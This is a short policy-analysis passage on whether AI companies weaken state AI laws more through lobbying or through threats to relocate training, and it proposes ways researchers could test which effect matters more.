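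Some lobbying supports regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards. A company might do this because it is concerned about AI risks, already follows similar rules, or wants its competitors to have the same costs. AI companies' total political spending is therefore a poor measure of how much they weaken the law.

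On present evidence, lobbying has probably had a larger effect than relocation. No frontier developer has moved its training to escape an AI law, whereas state bills have become noticeably weaker after companies objected. But we don't know how much of that change the companies caused, because governors and legislators had their own doubts about some of the bills and other groups also lobbied.

Researchers could test this by comparing each draft of a law with the companies' written objections. If legislators mostly removed the clauses that companies had attacked and kept equally costly clauses that the companies had ignored, lobbying would be a likely cause of the changes. Company documents would also help, especially any that compare the cost of a foreign cluster with the cost of opposing a bill. Such documents sometimes become public through lawsuits.

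Lobbying would be harder to separate from the threat of relocation. A legislator may weaken a bill because a company has hinted that it might leave, even if the company could not carry out the threat. One test would be to compare the concessions companies win on rules they could escape by moving with those they win on rules that apply wherever they sell. If the concessions are equally large, legislators are probably responding to something other than a fear that the companies will leave.
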